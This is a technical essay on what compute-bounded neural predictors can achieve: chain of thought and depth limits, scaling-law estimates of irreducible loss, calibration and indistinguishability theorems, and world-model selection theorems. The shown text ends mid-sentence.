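Chain of thought removes the limit on what a fixed-depth network can compute only if the chain can be as long as necessary. In that case, no fixed class of computable problems is out of reach, as the last row of the table shows. But every real chain has a length limit, and networks with chains of polynomial length can solve exactly the problems that are solvable in polynomial time. If one-way functions exist, polynomial time isn't enough to invert them.

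In the hash documents described earlier, chain of thought would help only when the string comes before its hash. Computing SHA-256 takes many sequential rounds, possibly too many for one pass, but a model could write them out and then predict the hash. When the hash comes first, recovering the string would remain infeasible. If the model tried one string per token, a billion tokens would cover only about 2^30 of the 2^128 possibilities. Chain of thought therefore replaces a limit on depth with a limit on running time, and it brings the predictor closer to the unbounded optimum only where the gap came from too few serial steps.

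In ordinary training on text, the model predicts each token in one pass, without first writing a chain of thought. The depth limit therefore applies in full on a page that gives only the result of a long calculation. Writing a private chain of 1,000 tokens before every prediction could lower the loss on such pages, but it would take roughly a thousand times as many passes. The best one-pass predictor and the best predictor that writes a chain first are therefore optimal for different compute budgets. A loss curve for one-pass prediction isn't evidence of how well the model predicts after reasoning.

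Mozer and colleagues accept that chains of thought get around the depth limit but call them a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically. They describe a model that read about a man with a fishing pole who drove to "the bank". The model arrived at the meaning "river bank" only in its deeper layers, so its early layers couldn't use that meaning when processing later words, and it then said the bank probably had a cash machine. Mozer and colleagues would rather feed information from deep layers back to shallow ones as the model reads. Running the same layers several times on each token isn't enough, because the state still moves upwards and the number of repetitions is limited. Full feedback removes this limit, but training can then no longer process all the tokens in parallel.

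### Models tested without their chain

He and colleagues tested how much existing reasoning models depend on their chains by replacing each finished chain with filler and asking for the answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, this lowered the accuracy of four open models by 0.52 to 0.60. On problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 0.82. These models therefore depend heavily on the content of their chains. The drop doesn't show that the problems are beyond a single pass, because nobody knows the highest accuracy a single pass could reach on either test, and a model trained to answer directly might do better.

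The same caution applies to their test with five objects described in words. Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 on lists of four rearrangements with chain of thought, and no Qwen3 model scored above 0.03 without it. Limited depth is unlikely to explain the low scores, because a two-layer network trained on the task can track eight rearrangements. Without chain of thought, the models did equally badly on 60-position clock addition, which is well within TC0. Having to find each rearrangement in a long prompt, or lack of practice at answering directly, would explain both failures.

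Gould, Ward and colleagues made a broader measurement in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), using over 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They estimated each model's time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes correctly half the time. According to Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation that published the results, they tested 14 models from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5 and used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from reasoning before they answered. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of roughly three minutes, and the horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019.

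*Measuring no CoT math time horizon*, an earlier test by the same organisation, required models to answer easy mathematics problems immediately. Its time horizons are less certain because they rely on a language model's estimates of how long a typical AIME participant would take, rather than measured human times.

These results show that models can do more and more without visible reasoning, but they don't show how many serial steps the models perform. A task that takes a person three minutes may consist mostly of recalling facts or checking many possibilities, which a network can do in parallel. Some of the 43 benchmarks also allow long answers or several turns, so the answer's tokens can carry intermediate results from one forward pass to the next.

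Finding where depth limits a large model would require tasks with one-token answers in which only the number of dependent steps varies. Training matched models on five-object tracking and on 60-position addition would show whether failures come from order-sensitive tracking or from general difficulty with the format. Varying the number of layers at a fixed parameter count would then show whether the longest sequence a model can track keeps growing roughly with the square of depth.

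## What scaling laws say about the distance to either optimum

A scaling law usually includes a constant, the irreducible loss, that the loss approaches as the network and the dataset grow without limit. Many people interpret this constant as the entropy of text. If they are right, subtracting it from a model's loss gives the distance to the unbounded optimum.

### The law and the best split of a budget

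The best-known law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, which fitted it to over 400 transformers with up to 16 billion parameters:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is the irreducible loss. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, with the loss in nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the law gives

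1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

On this fit, even an infinitely large network with unlimited data would have a loss only 13% lower.

Training takes about 6ND operations. The forward pass needs two per weight for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass, which computes the gradient, needs twice as many. With a fixed budget C = 6ND, a larger network has to train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the law and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

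αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At this point, a 1% larger network would lower the loss by as much as 1% more data. Combining the condition with the budget gives the compute-optimal allocation:

N_opt = G·(C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt = (1/G)·(C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

When α and β are similar, both N and D grow roughly as the square root of C, so a budget 100 times larger calls for about ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

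Chinchilla doesn't satisfy the condition under the published constants. The left side is 0.34 × 0.083 = 0.028 and the right side is 0.28 × 0.163 = 0.046, so a smaller network with more data should have done better. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the discrepancy to errors in these constants by reconstructing 240 of the training runs from the colours of points in a published plot and refitting the law. The original fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, and rounding the constants for publication made the fit worse.

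| Fit | E | Size term for Chinchilla | Data term for Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 | About 70 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 | About 20 |

The new ratio agrees with the one used for Chinchilla and with two other methods in the original paper. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also supports the original advice on allocation. The estimate of E is much less certain. The two fits predict losses for Chinchilla that differ by only 2%, but the estimated distance from Chinchilla to the asymptote fell by more than a third, from 0.25 to 0.16 nats.

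### Compute-optimal is not compute-bounded

Compute-optimal allocation is the best choice of N and D for one architecture and one training method, whereas the compute-bounded optimum is the best of all programs within the budget. The loss of a compute-optimal transformer is therefore only an upper bound on the loss of the bounded optimum, and the scaling law provides no lower bound.

Other architectures show that the bound isn't tight. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), a recurrent architecture, xLSTM, reached a lower loss than transformers at every training compute budget, over a range of almost five orders of magnitude. Those transformers were therefore not at the bounded optimum for their training compute, and there is no reason to think xLSTM is either.

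The training method matters too. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained small transformers with two different rules for scaling the initial weights and learning rates. The exponent on N was about 0.35 with the standard rule and about 0.5 with the other, although the context length and batch size also differed. They suggest that choosing the best optimiser for each size might remove the power law in N, because small models often fail to learn what they could represent. The term A/N^α is usually read as the shortfall of the best transformer with N parameters. If Barkeshli and colleagues are right, part of it is a failure of training, as the third view would predict.

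### How firmly the data determine E

E is extrapolated rather than observed directly, and quite different constants can fit the same runs. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, searched for constants that fitted four published sets of runs at least as well as those from the standard procedure. At 300 times the largest training budget, the alternatives' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Optimising the fits better would remove some of this difference, because the standard procedure's fitting error was between 2% and 180% above the minimum. But on artificial data, estimates from two fits with errors within 1% of the minimum still differed by a factor of about 75.

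The fitted constant E can be too low or too high. *Predict before you train* (2026) applies the law to networks that sort jets, the sprays of particles from a collision, into 210 classes. The best possible loss on this task is above zero, but refitting gave values of E from 0 to about 0.2 with almost no change in the quality of the fit, because a change in the data exponent can compensate for a change in E. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) studies networks that compress and reconstruct the internal activity of a language model. A large enough network could do this perfectly, so the true minimum is zero, but the law fitted substantially better with a positive constant.

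The fitted values also depend on the choice of formula. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) reports a large E for computer code with the Chinchilla formula and a value near zero with another, Farseer. The paper defends the near-zero value by noting that a run of 4,095 tokens almost never occurs twice in a dataset, so in that dataset it determines the next token. This is true of data that a network has memorised, but in new code an equally unusual prefix can still have several plausible continuations. *Skaling* (2026) adds an exponent that couples the size and data terms. The formula for the best split between size and data stays the same, but the fitted constants change, and so does the recommended ratio of tokens to parameters.

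E also depends on the training data. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) projects E from about 700 runs, and finds it lowest for a mixture of one-third rephrased web text and two-thirds ordinary web text, and highest for ordinary web text alone. If all the networks were tested on the same text, the entropy of that text can't explain the difference in E, so part of E must reflect what the networks learned.

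Even a perfect predictor has a higher loss when its context is short. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) shows that if a predictor sees only the last l tokens, its lowest possible loss exceeds the entropy of the text by the divergence between the full-context and limited-context probabilities. Barkeshli and colleagues fitted loss floors of 3.18 and 2.80 nats per token to the same web text in two set-ups with at most 100 tokens of context. Both floors are probably well above the entropy, because *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found that the loss on many kinds of English text keeps falling as context grows to at least 10,000 characters.

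*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolates the losses of publicly released models to 0.593 bits per byte, given 512 bytes of context. The best of its reference models, Kimi-K2-Base, achieved 0.638, so on this estimate further scaling could remove only about 7% of that model's loss.

### What the asymptote means

Even a perfect extrapolation would only give the limit for one family of models under one training method. That limit is

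entropy of the text + the divergence that remains however large N and D become

The second term is zero only if the family approaches the Bayes-optimal predictor. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) equates irreducible loss with entropy only "under plausible assumptions" about infinite data and compute. Later papers often omit this condition. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* states that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes the floor as exactly the Bayes-optimal loss. The entropy term in the decomposition of log loss is the Bayes-optimal loss, but the fitted constant does not necessarily equal that term.

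Suppose one token in every 100 is a byte from a secure pseudorandom generator with a short seed and a very long output. No feasible network can predict these bytes noticeably better than by giving all 256 values equal probability, so each has a loss of ln 256, or about 5.55 nats. They add 0.055 nats per token to E but almost nothing to the true entropy. If E and the entropy were both 1.82 before the bytes replaced ordinary tokens, E would now be about 1.86 and the entropy about 1.80.

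Now suppose the bytes are truly random. Every feasible network has almost exactly the same loss as before, at every size and amount of data, but the entropy is now 1.85 as well, 0.055 nats higher than in the first corpus. A better method of fitting the loss curves wouldn't reveal this difference, because telling the corpora apart efficiently would break the generator.

For real text, the uncertainty in E would hide a gap of this size. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate E with a standard error of 0.03 nats, and their value differs from the original by 0.12 nats. The rough estimates above for hash-like strings in training text were at most 0.008 bits per token, or about 0.006 nats.

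*Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) treats the floor as depending only on the information in the data. It offers a proof that reversible transformations of the data leave the scaling exponents unchanged, while transformations that destroy information can raise the floor. But encryption with a fixed key is reversible, and no feasible training run would learn to predict a corpus encrypted with a secure cipher. The result can therefore hold for real networks only when they can learn to undo the transformation.

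### Training compute and compute per prediction

The budget in the law is training compute, 6ND. A single prediction takes about 2N operations, or 1.4 × 10^11 for Chinchilla. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising the training loss with a fixed training budget. Once a model has processed more than three times as many tokens in use as in training, its predictions have taken more compute than its training. A developer who expects heavy use may therefore prefer a smaller network trained for longer.

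Looped transformers run the same layers several times on each token, which raises the compute per prediction without adding parameters. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) accounts for this by replacing N in both compute formulas with the number of parameters the network would have if each pass used its own copy of the layers. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) adds an exponent to the Chinchilla law to measure how well extra passes substitute for extra parameters. If the exponent is 0, extra passes don't help, and if it is between 0 and 1, they help less than spending the same compute on an ordinary network.

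In *Parcae* (2026), the best number of loops grew as about the 0.4 power of training compute, so with ten times the compute, it was best to use about 2.5 times as many loops, as well as more data. Adding loops after training also lowered the loss, but the gains levelled off.

Extra passes, like the tokens in a chain of thought, change the class of predictors that the optimum is taken over. As N goes to infinity in the ordinary law, compute per prediction becomes unlimited, but much of that growth can go into width. Among the models whose compute *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* lists, the parameter count grows about 90-fold while the number of layers grows only from 10 to 40. An E fitted to such one-pass networks therefore isn't a lower bound on the loss of networks that take more steps per token.

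### Experiments that could separate entropy from difficulty

To separate the two terms in the asymptote, researchers need sources that have known entropy and that differ in how much computation it takes to predict them. They could then fit a scaling law to networks trained on each source and compare E with the entropy.

Barkeshli and colleagues came closest to this. They trained two-layer transformers on random walks over a graph of 8,192 points, each with about 13 neighbours on average. The walk moves to a random neighbour at each step, so its entropy is about ln 13, or 2.6 nats. The loss followed a power law plus a constant, even though neither the walks nor the graph contains power laws. We can use a source like this to test whether a fit recovers a known entropy, but not to test the effect of computational difficulty, because a predictor only needs to count which points follow each other.

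They also trained on text generated by small transformers. The fitted floors were 4.04 nats for text from a one-layer generator and 3.81 nats for text from a two-layer one. They used these floors as estimates of the text's entropy, an assumption the experiment would need to test. Results on text from a four-layer generator were nearly identical to those for two layers. They suspect that a two-layer network can't clearly distinguish four-layer text from two-layer text. If so, a predictor of limited depth can't detect the extra structure, though the two kinds of text might also have similar entropies.

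A good estimate of the entropy of generated text takes little compute. Barkeshli and colleagues consider this entropy infeasible to compute because it would take exponentially many samples, but that applies to an exact sum over all sequences. The generator supplies the true probability of every token it samples, so its average log loss on its own text estimates the entropy, probably to within 0.01 nats after a million tokens. Researchers could generate text with a deep transformer, measure its entropy this way, and fit scaling laws both to shallower networks and to networks with the generator's depth. If E exceeded the entropy only for the shallower networks, limited depth would be the likely cause. If E was too high even for networks large enough to contain the generator, the problem would be in training.

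A second experiment would hold the apparent randomness fixed and vary how hard the bytes are to predict. Researchers could replace 1% of the bytes in ordinary text with random bytes in one corpus, and with the output of progressively stronger pseudorandom generators in others. For a secure generator, the result already follows from the theorems. Weaker generators would be more informative, because larger networks would learn to predict bytes that small ones could not. A law fitted to the small networks would then give an E higher than the loss the larger ones eventually reach.

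No published study appears to have fitted scaling laws to sources that look equally random but differ in computational difficulty. *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws* (2024) varies the complexity of text generated from formal grammars, but it estimates entropy with gzip, a fast compression program that cannot distinguish a secure generator's output from random data. The gap that Finzi and colleagues found on their reversed cellular automaton is better evidence on difficulty, because the minimum loss for that task is known.

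## Guarantees that hold at the bounded optimum

If a network has the lowest loss of all networks its size, we can prove some things about its predictions, even though a loss curve cannot show how far that loss is from the entropy of the data. The proofs compare the network with a slightly larger one. If a small correction would improve the predictions, a network with room for the correction has a lower loss. Loss cannot go below zero, so the lowest loss can fall by a given amount only a limited number of times as networks grow.

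### Minimising the loss can leave a bias

The best predictor in a limited class isn't always right on average. Suppose an input x is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the outcome is a fair coin toss either way. If the class contains only multiples of x, the member with the lowest squared loss is 0.3x, which gives heads a probability of 0.3 when x is 1 and 0.6 when x is 2. Adding 0.2 whenever x is 1 would lower the loss, but the corrected predictor would no longer be a multiple of x.

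Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that logistic regression can have the same problem. The problem disappears if the model class contains the true probabilities, because those probabilities minimise the loss. The paper's theorem covers neural networks whose predictions may be far from the true probabilities.

The property they prove is multicalibration, which requires predictions to be right on average within every group that a given class of functions can pick out. These functions are called auditors. An auditor c reads the input x and the prediction f(x), and outputs a number between −1 and 1. If the outcome y is 1 or 0, the predictor f is multicalibrated to within γ when every auditor in the class satisfies

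|E[c(x, f(x)) · (y − f(x))]| ≤ γ

Suppose f predicts the probability that the next token is a full stop. One auditor might output 1 when the sentence already has more than 30 words and f's prediction is below 20%, and 0 otherwise. If such contexts make up 5% of the text, and f predicts 10% in them while full stops follow 30% of the time, the expectation is 0.05 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.01.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced multicalibration and achieved it by repeatedly searching for an auditor that finds an error and patching the predictor. The resulting predictor is only slightly more complex than the groups. Błasiok and colleagues show that minimising the loss usually has the same effect, without a search for auditors.

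### Why the bias disappears at most sizes

Let f be a network with n nodes, and let c be an auditor that a network with k nodes can compute. Write β for the error that the auditor finds, E[c · (y − f)]. The correction adds βc to the prediction. Expanding the square gives the new loss:

E[(y − f − βc)²] = E[(y − f)²] − 2β² + β²E[c²] ≤ E[(y − f)²] − β²

The inequality holds because c² is at most 1. If the corrected prediction falls below 0 or above 1, moving it back to the nearest allowed value brings it closer to the outcome, so the loss falls further. In the full-stop example, the correction lowers the squared loss by at least 0.0001. Adding the full 0.2 in those contexts would lower the loss by 0.002, but the proof works without the best correction.

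The corrected predictor is itself a network, with n nodes for f, k for the auditor and two more to keep the output between 0 and 1. Let OPT(n) be the lowest loss of any network with n nodes. If the loss of f is within ε of OPT(n), then

β² ≤ OPT(n) − OPT(n + k + 2) + ε

A large error is therefore possible only at sizes where k + 2 extra nodes would lower the best loss by a lot. Squared loss lies between 0 and 1, and the best loss never rises with size. So if size increases in steps of k + 2, the drops in the best loss add up to at most 1, and no more than 1/α drops can exceed α. It takes k + 2 such sequences to cover every size, so the drop exceeds α at no more than (k + 2)/α sizes. At every other size, any network whose loss is within ε of the minimum is multicalibrated to within √(α + ε).

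This argument does not use the true probabilities. Błasiok and colleagues extend it to log loss, and from neural networks to any family of predictors in which a slightly larger predictor can incorporate the correction.

### How strong the guarantee is

If the minimisation is exact, then for auditors with k = 1,000 nodes and α = 0.01, at most 100,200 sizes are unlucky. At all other sizes, the error measured by any auditor is at most γ = 0.1. This guarantee is weak, because the bound on the average error within a group is γ divided by the group's share of the data. A group that makes up half the data can still have an average error of 0.2, and for a group that makes up a tenth of it, the bound is 1, so no average error is excluded.

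With α = 0.0001, the bound falls to 0.01, so the average error is at most 0.02 for half the data and 0.1 for a tenth of it. But as many as 10,020,000 sizes may be unlucky, possibly including every size below ten million nodes. If each node can feed every later one, as the theorem allows, a network with ten million nodes can have about 50 trillion weights. A more careful count cuts both numbers of unlucky sizes by about three quarters, because a network that always predicts one half already has a squared loss of 1/4.

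The theorem doesn't identify the sizes at which the guarantee can fail, but a developer who picks a size at random from a range containing many more sizes than these will probably avoid them. Another solution is to penalise size by minimising the loss plus αn/(k + 2). Adding an auditor's correction to the network then raises the penalty by α. If the auditor has found an error above √α, the correction lowers the loss by more than α, so no auditor can find such an error in a network that minimises the total, whatever the network's size.

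Błasiok and colleagues show that a better proof can't shorten the list of unlucky sizes for a simpler family, in which a predictor's size is the number of input bits it reads. Suppose the outcome is the majority vote of 1,001 random bits. For any predictor that reads at most 900 of them, an auditor can take the majority of 101 unread bits and find an error of just over 0.1. Every size from 0 to 900 is therefore unlucky at α = 0.01. The general bound on the number of unlucky sizes for this family is k/α, or 10,100 with k = 101, and the number in such examples matches it up to a constant factor as k and α vary. A better bound for neural networks would have to use a property specific to them.

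The auditor in that example does not take the prediction as an input. Casacuberta and colleagues note that passing all auditors of this kind is the same as satisfying the indistinguishability condition in the regularity lemma, which also underlies the characterisation of pseudoentropy above.

A predictor can be multicalibrated and still be very far from the unbounded optimum. For example, if a predictor assigns probability one half to every output bit of a secure pseudorandom generator with a short seed, no efficient auditor can find more than a negligible calibration error.

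### Text that small tests cannot tell from real text

Predictions that are right on average for each token might still produce text with obvious faults when a language model writes many tokens in a row. Cao and Vempala prove a guarantee for stretches of k tokens. Their distinguisher reads a real text up to some position, then k more tokens that are either the real continuation or the model's. It outputs 1 if it detects a fault and 0 otherwise. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs 1 for the model's continuations than for the real ones, averaged over all positions.

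The theorem states that minimising a recurrent network's next-token loss yields a network against which no recurrent distinguisher of bounded size and running time has an advantage above ε.

As with auditors, the proof turns a successful test into a correction. Suppose a distinguisher has advantage α. Cut the text into blocks of k tokens. The first block can start in k different places, and for at least one of these choices the average advantage over the blocks is at least α. Within each block, multiply the model's probability for every continuation that the distinguisher flags by e^(−α), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. On average this lowers the loss on a block by at least

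α · (share flagged in the model's text − share flagged in real text) − α²/2

The first term averages at least α², so the saving is about α²/2 per block, or α²/2k per token. The paper's guarantee is half of that, α²/4k per token.

For example, suppose a test for unmatched brackets flags 21% of the model's ten-token continuations and 1% of real ones, an advantage of 0.2. Multiplying the probabilities of the flagged continuations by e^(−0.2), or 0.82, and rescaling lowers the model's rate from 21% to about 18%, with a guaranteed reduction in loss of 0.001 nats per token. Further corrections can lower the rate more.

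The following procedure works without knowing the distinguisher. It trains the best network of one size and the best of the next size up, where the larger size leaves room for one correction. If the larger network's loss is lower by less than ε²/4k, the procedure outputs the smaller network, because correcting for a distinguisher with an advantage above ε would have lowered the loss by more than that. Otherwise, it moves up a size and repeats.

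This procedure usually needs only two sizes. A network that gives every token equal probability has a loss of ln|Σ|, where |Σ| is the vocabulary size, so the loss can fall by ε²/4k at most 4k·ln|Σ|/ε² times. Cao and Vempala draw the starting size at random from a list of ten times that many sizes, so with probability at least 0.9, the first comparison shows a small enough drop.

The size of the resulting network grows as k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the distinguishers it has to pass, and does not depend on document length. The number of bits in each node is also polynomial, so the construction does not rely on very long numbers to perform a huge computation. Bounding the advantage directly from the divergence would require a much better model. If δ is the divergence per token, the advantage is at most √(kδ/2), so with k = 10 this bound guarantees ε = 0.1 only if the model is within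 0.002 nats per token of the unbounded optimum.

### The running time

The network's running time per token has no such modest bound. For a vocabulary of constant size, the paper states it as the distinguisher's running time multiplied by

(k · 2^k)^O(k/ε²)

where O(k/ε²) means at most a constant times k/ε². Take a vocabulary of two tokens, k = 10 and ε = 0.1. The loss threshold is 0.00025 nats. Even for the smallest starting size, the number of steps per token that the procedure allows has more than 13,600 digits.

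The long running time comes from the correction. How far the corrected network lowers the probability of the next token depends on which continuations the distinguisher would flag and how likely the old network was to generate them. The corrected network computes this by running the old network on every possible continuation of k tokens. With 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary and k = 10, there are about 10^47 of them. The next correction runs the corrected network in the same way, so the running times multiply.

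The number of nodes grows much more slowly because the network can reuse them. In a simpler version of the construction, each correction doubles the network's size because it needs two copies of the old network, one to track the text so far and one to try out continuations. Cao and Vempala avoid the doubling by copying only the nodes that hold the network's memory.

For a single yes-or-no outcome, the correction adds only the auditor's own nodes and two more, because the auditor reads the input and the prediction, which are already available. With k tokens, whether a token is a mistake can depend on what the model would generate after it, so the correction has to include the model itself.

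### Checking an answer and producing one

Cao and Vempala argue that some overhead of this kind "appears to be inevitable for certain hard distributions". Suppose each document gives a large random number followed by its prime factors. A small distinguisher can multiply the factors, compare the product with the number, and check that each factor is prime. To pass this test, a model has to factor the number.

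They state this precisely for products of two random primes. Suppose no polynomial-time algorithm can factor more than 1% of such products once the primes are long enough. Then an efficient program can still generate the documents exactly, but the output of every efficient next-token model has a statistical distance of at least 0.99 from them, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap.

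The other example is satisfiability. The prompt is a logical formula, and the continuation assigns true or false to each variable so that the whole formula is true. Checking an answer is quick because it only requires substituting the values, but finding one is NP-hard. This example is weaker evidence about a training distribution, because the formulas in the data could be easy.

The hash-first documents show that the best predictor under a realistic time limit can have the lowest achievable loss and still write text that fails a simple check. When this predictor writes a string to follow a real hash, any program that can compute SHA-256 will detect the mistake almost every time. Correcting the mistake would require finding a string that matches the hash, which no network within the limit can do. Cao and Vempala's theorem avoids this problem by letting the running time grow along with the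 network.

This reasoning justifies much less computation than the theorem uses. Trying every continuation of k binary tokens once takes 2^k attempts, which is enough to factor a number or satisfy a formula when the answer fits in k tokens. The theorem raises a quantity of that size to a power of order k/ε². Cao and Vempala do not prove that the extra computation is necessary, and they suggest that dynamic programming or random sampling could replace full enumeration for suitably structured data.

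### From minimisers to trained networks

Both theorems assume a network at or very near the minimum for its class, and neither covers gradient descent. A network stuck at chance on a parity function, as in the experiments above, always predicts one half. A small auditor that outputs the parity as +1 or −1 detects an error of 0.5, the largest possible for that prediction, and adding half the auditor's output would make every prediction correct. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the trained network isn't the minimiser.

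Błasiok and colleagues warn against reading their result as "fairness comes for free", but they suggest it may apply to language models, most of which train on each text only once. Stochastic gradient descent then directly optimizes the expected loss, so if a long enough run gets close to the minimum, most of the resulting networks will be multicalibrated. The parity experiments also used fresh data at every step, so training on each example once doesn't ensure that a run gets close to the minimum.

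The guarantees also cover only a network's outputs. Two networks that make the same predictions pass the same auditors and distinguishers, even if one looks up its answers in a table and the other calculates them.

In 2023, Błasiok and colleagues knew of no experiment that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets, but there is some evidence from smaller tasks. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, on some benchmarks, models trained and then calibrated in the ordinary way are better multicalibrated than models trained with part of the data set aside for a separate multicalibration step. This fits the theorem, but the ordinary models may also have benefited from more training data.

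*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) applies the idea to language models' confidence in the meaning of their answers. It proves that a model is calibrated in this sense exactly when no change from a particular family would lower its loss, and cites the theorem of Błasiok and colleagues as partial justification for expecting this of language models. It then tests predictions about which models and tasks should be calibrated. The predictions depend on the assumption that a model trained on general text is also close to optimal, in this limited sense, on each test set separately, which a low average loss doesn't guarantee for a rare kind of text.

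No published work appears to extend Cao and Vempala's theorem to transformers. Their construction relies on a recurrent network that can run for many steps between tokens. A transformer would have to try the continuations in parallel, which takes exponential width, and translating the construction directly would add layers with each correction.

The closest result for transformers, in *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (2026), is a proof that a negligible change to any next-token model's distribution can make the model low-regret, and that a small transformer can represent the changed model if one can represent the original. But when the change is exponentially small, no training procedure can efficiently distinguish samples from the two distributions, so minimising the loss on such samples can't efficiently steer training towards the low-regret model. The paper therefore trains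 low-regret transformers by masking part of the input instead.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) provides the most direct measurements of generated text. It compares a model's average loss on human text with the model's entropy, which is its average loss on text it generates. The two would match if no test that can compute the model's probabilities could tell its text from human text. The experiments used 19 base models with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. Each model was given the opening of a Wikipedia article, a story or a programming solution and continued it for up to 1,024 tokens.

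The loss on human text stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. For articles and stories, the mismatch between the two shrank roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so making a model ten times larger reduced it by only about 11%. For code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size roughly halved it. Cao and colleagues suggest that a model goes off course after it happens to write something it saw only once in training, and that such things are more common in ordinary text than in code.

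This doesn't contradict Cao and Vempala's theorem, because the models were not exact minimisers and a test that computes a model's probabilities may be too large for the theorem to cover. A low loss per token also allows large drift. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) restates a bound under which the mismatch over a whole text can grow roughly as the 1.5 power of its length.

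Common remedies, such as never sampling the least likely tokens, reduce the entropy but raise the loss on human text. Cao and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time procedure could remove the mismatch without raising the loss. The procedure adjusts the probability of each candidate token according to the expected entropy of what would follow it. They assume a black box that can learn to forecast this entropy, which replaces Cao and Vempala's enumeration of continuations. Forecasting would not replace enumeration for a test that checks prime factors, because forecasting which first digits lead to a correct answer would amount to factoring the number.

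## Whether theorems about world models apply to bounded agents

Selection theorems about world models go further than guarantees about a network's outputs. They show that an agent with low regret must have accurate information about how its environment responds to each action. Regret is measured against the best policy (rule for choosing actions) without a compute limit. An agent with limited compute can still have low regret by this measure, and the theorems then apply to it in full. But the best agent within a given compute budget might not have low regret, so this needs to be checked.

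### From regulators to causal models

The oldest of these results is the good regulator theorem, from Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (1970). In their setup, a system produces an event, a regulator responds to it, and the outcome depends on both. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. If a regulator's responses to the same event led to different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by choosing more often the responses that lead to whichever of those outcomes is more common overall. An optimal regulator's responses to an event must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so we can keep one response per event and drop the others. The simplest optimal regulator is then a function from events to responses, and Conant and Ashby count any such function as a model of the system.

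This is a very weak sense of "model", since a regulator that responds to every event in the same way also qualifies. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* reports an objection from John Wentworth, who wrote *Selection Theorems*, that the paper's claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's structure from information about it. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though they considered those unnecessarily complex. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee a good outcome. A commenter on *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth's attempt at a repair, imagines a regulator that could clear garbage from the streets only some of the time. It minimises the entropy by doing nothing, because the streets are then always full of garbage.

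In the repaired version, the regulator has to store what it observes before it learns which of many tasks it faces. If every difference between possible systems matters to some task, an optimal regulator must store everything its observations reveal about the system.

Later theorems also rely on the agent handling a variety of tasks. In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a similar result for an agent given many goals in one fixed environment. Coping with changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing many goals without them. Suppose a heater and a lamp always switch on and off together. To plan in that environment, an agent only needs to know how likely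 each combination is after each action, and those probabilities can be the same whether the heater controls the lamp or the lamp controls the heater. If someone later forces the lamp on, the agent has to know which device controls the other to predict whether the heater will also turn on.

### The 2025 theorem

The environment in the theorem is a controlled Markov process with a finite number of states and at least two actions. P(s′|s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. These probabilities never change, and for any two states, some sequence of actions can lead from the first to the second. The agent always sees the current state.

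A sub-goal asks the agent to reach one of a given set of states, or to take a given action in one, either now, at the next step, or eventually. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in five specified steps or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent chooses its actions without randomness, based on the goal and everything that has happened so far. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n,

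agent's probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the highest probability of success of any policy

If the best policy repairs the machine or finds the engineer 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues call this a bounded agent, but the bound applies to its failures, not its compute.

The theorem states that anyone who can query such an agent's policy can work out an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

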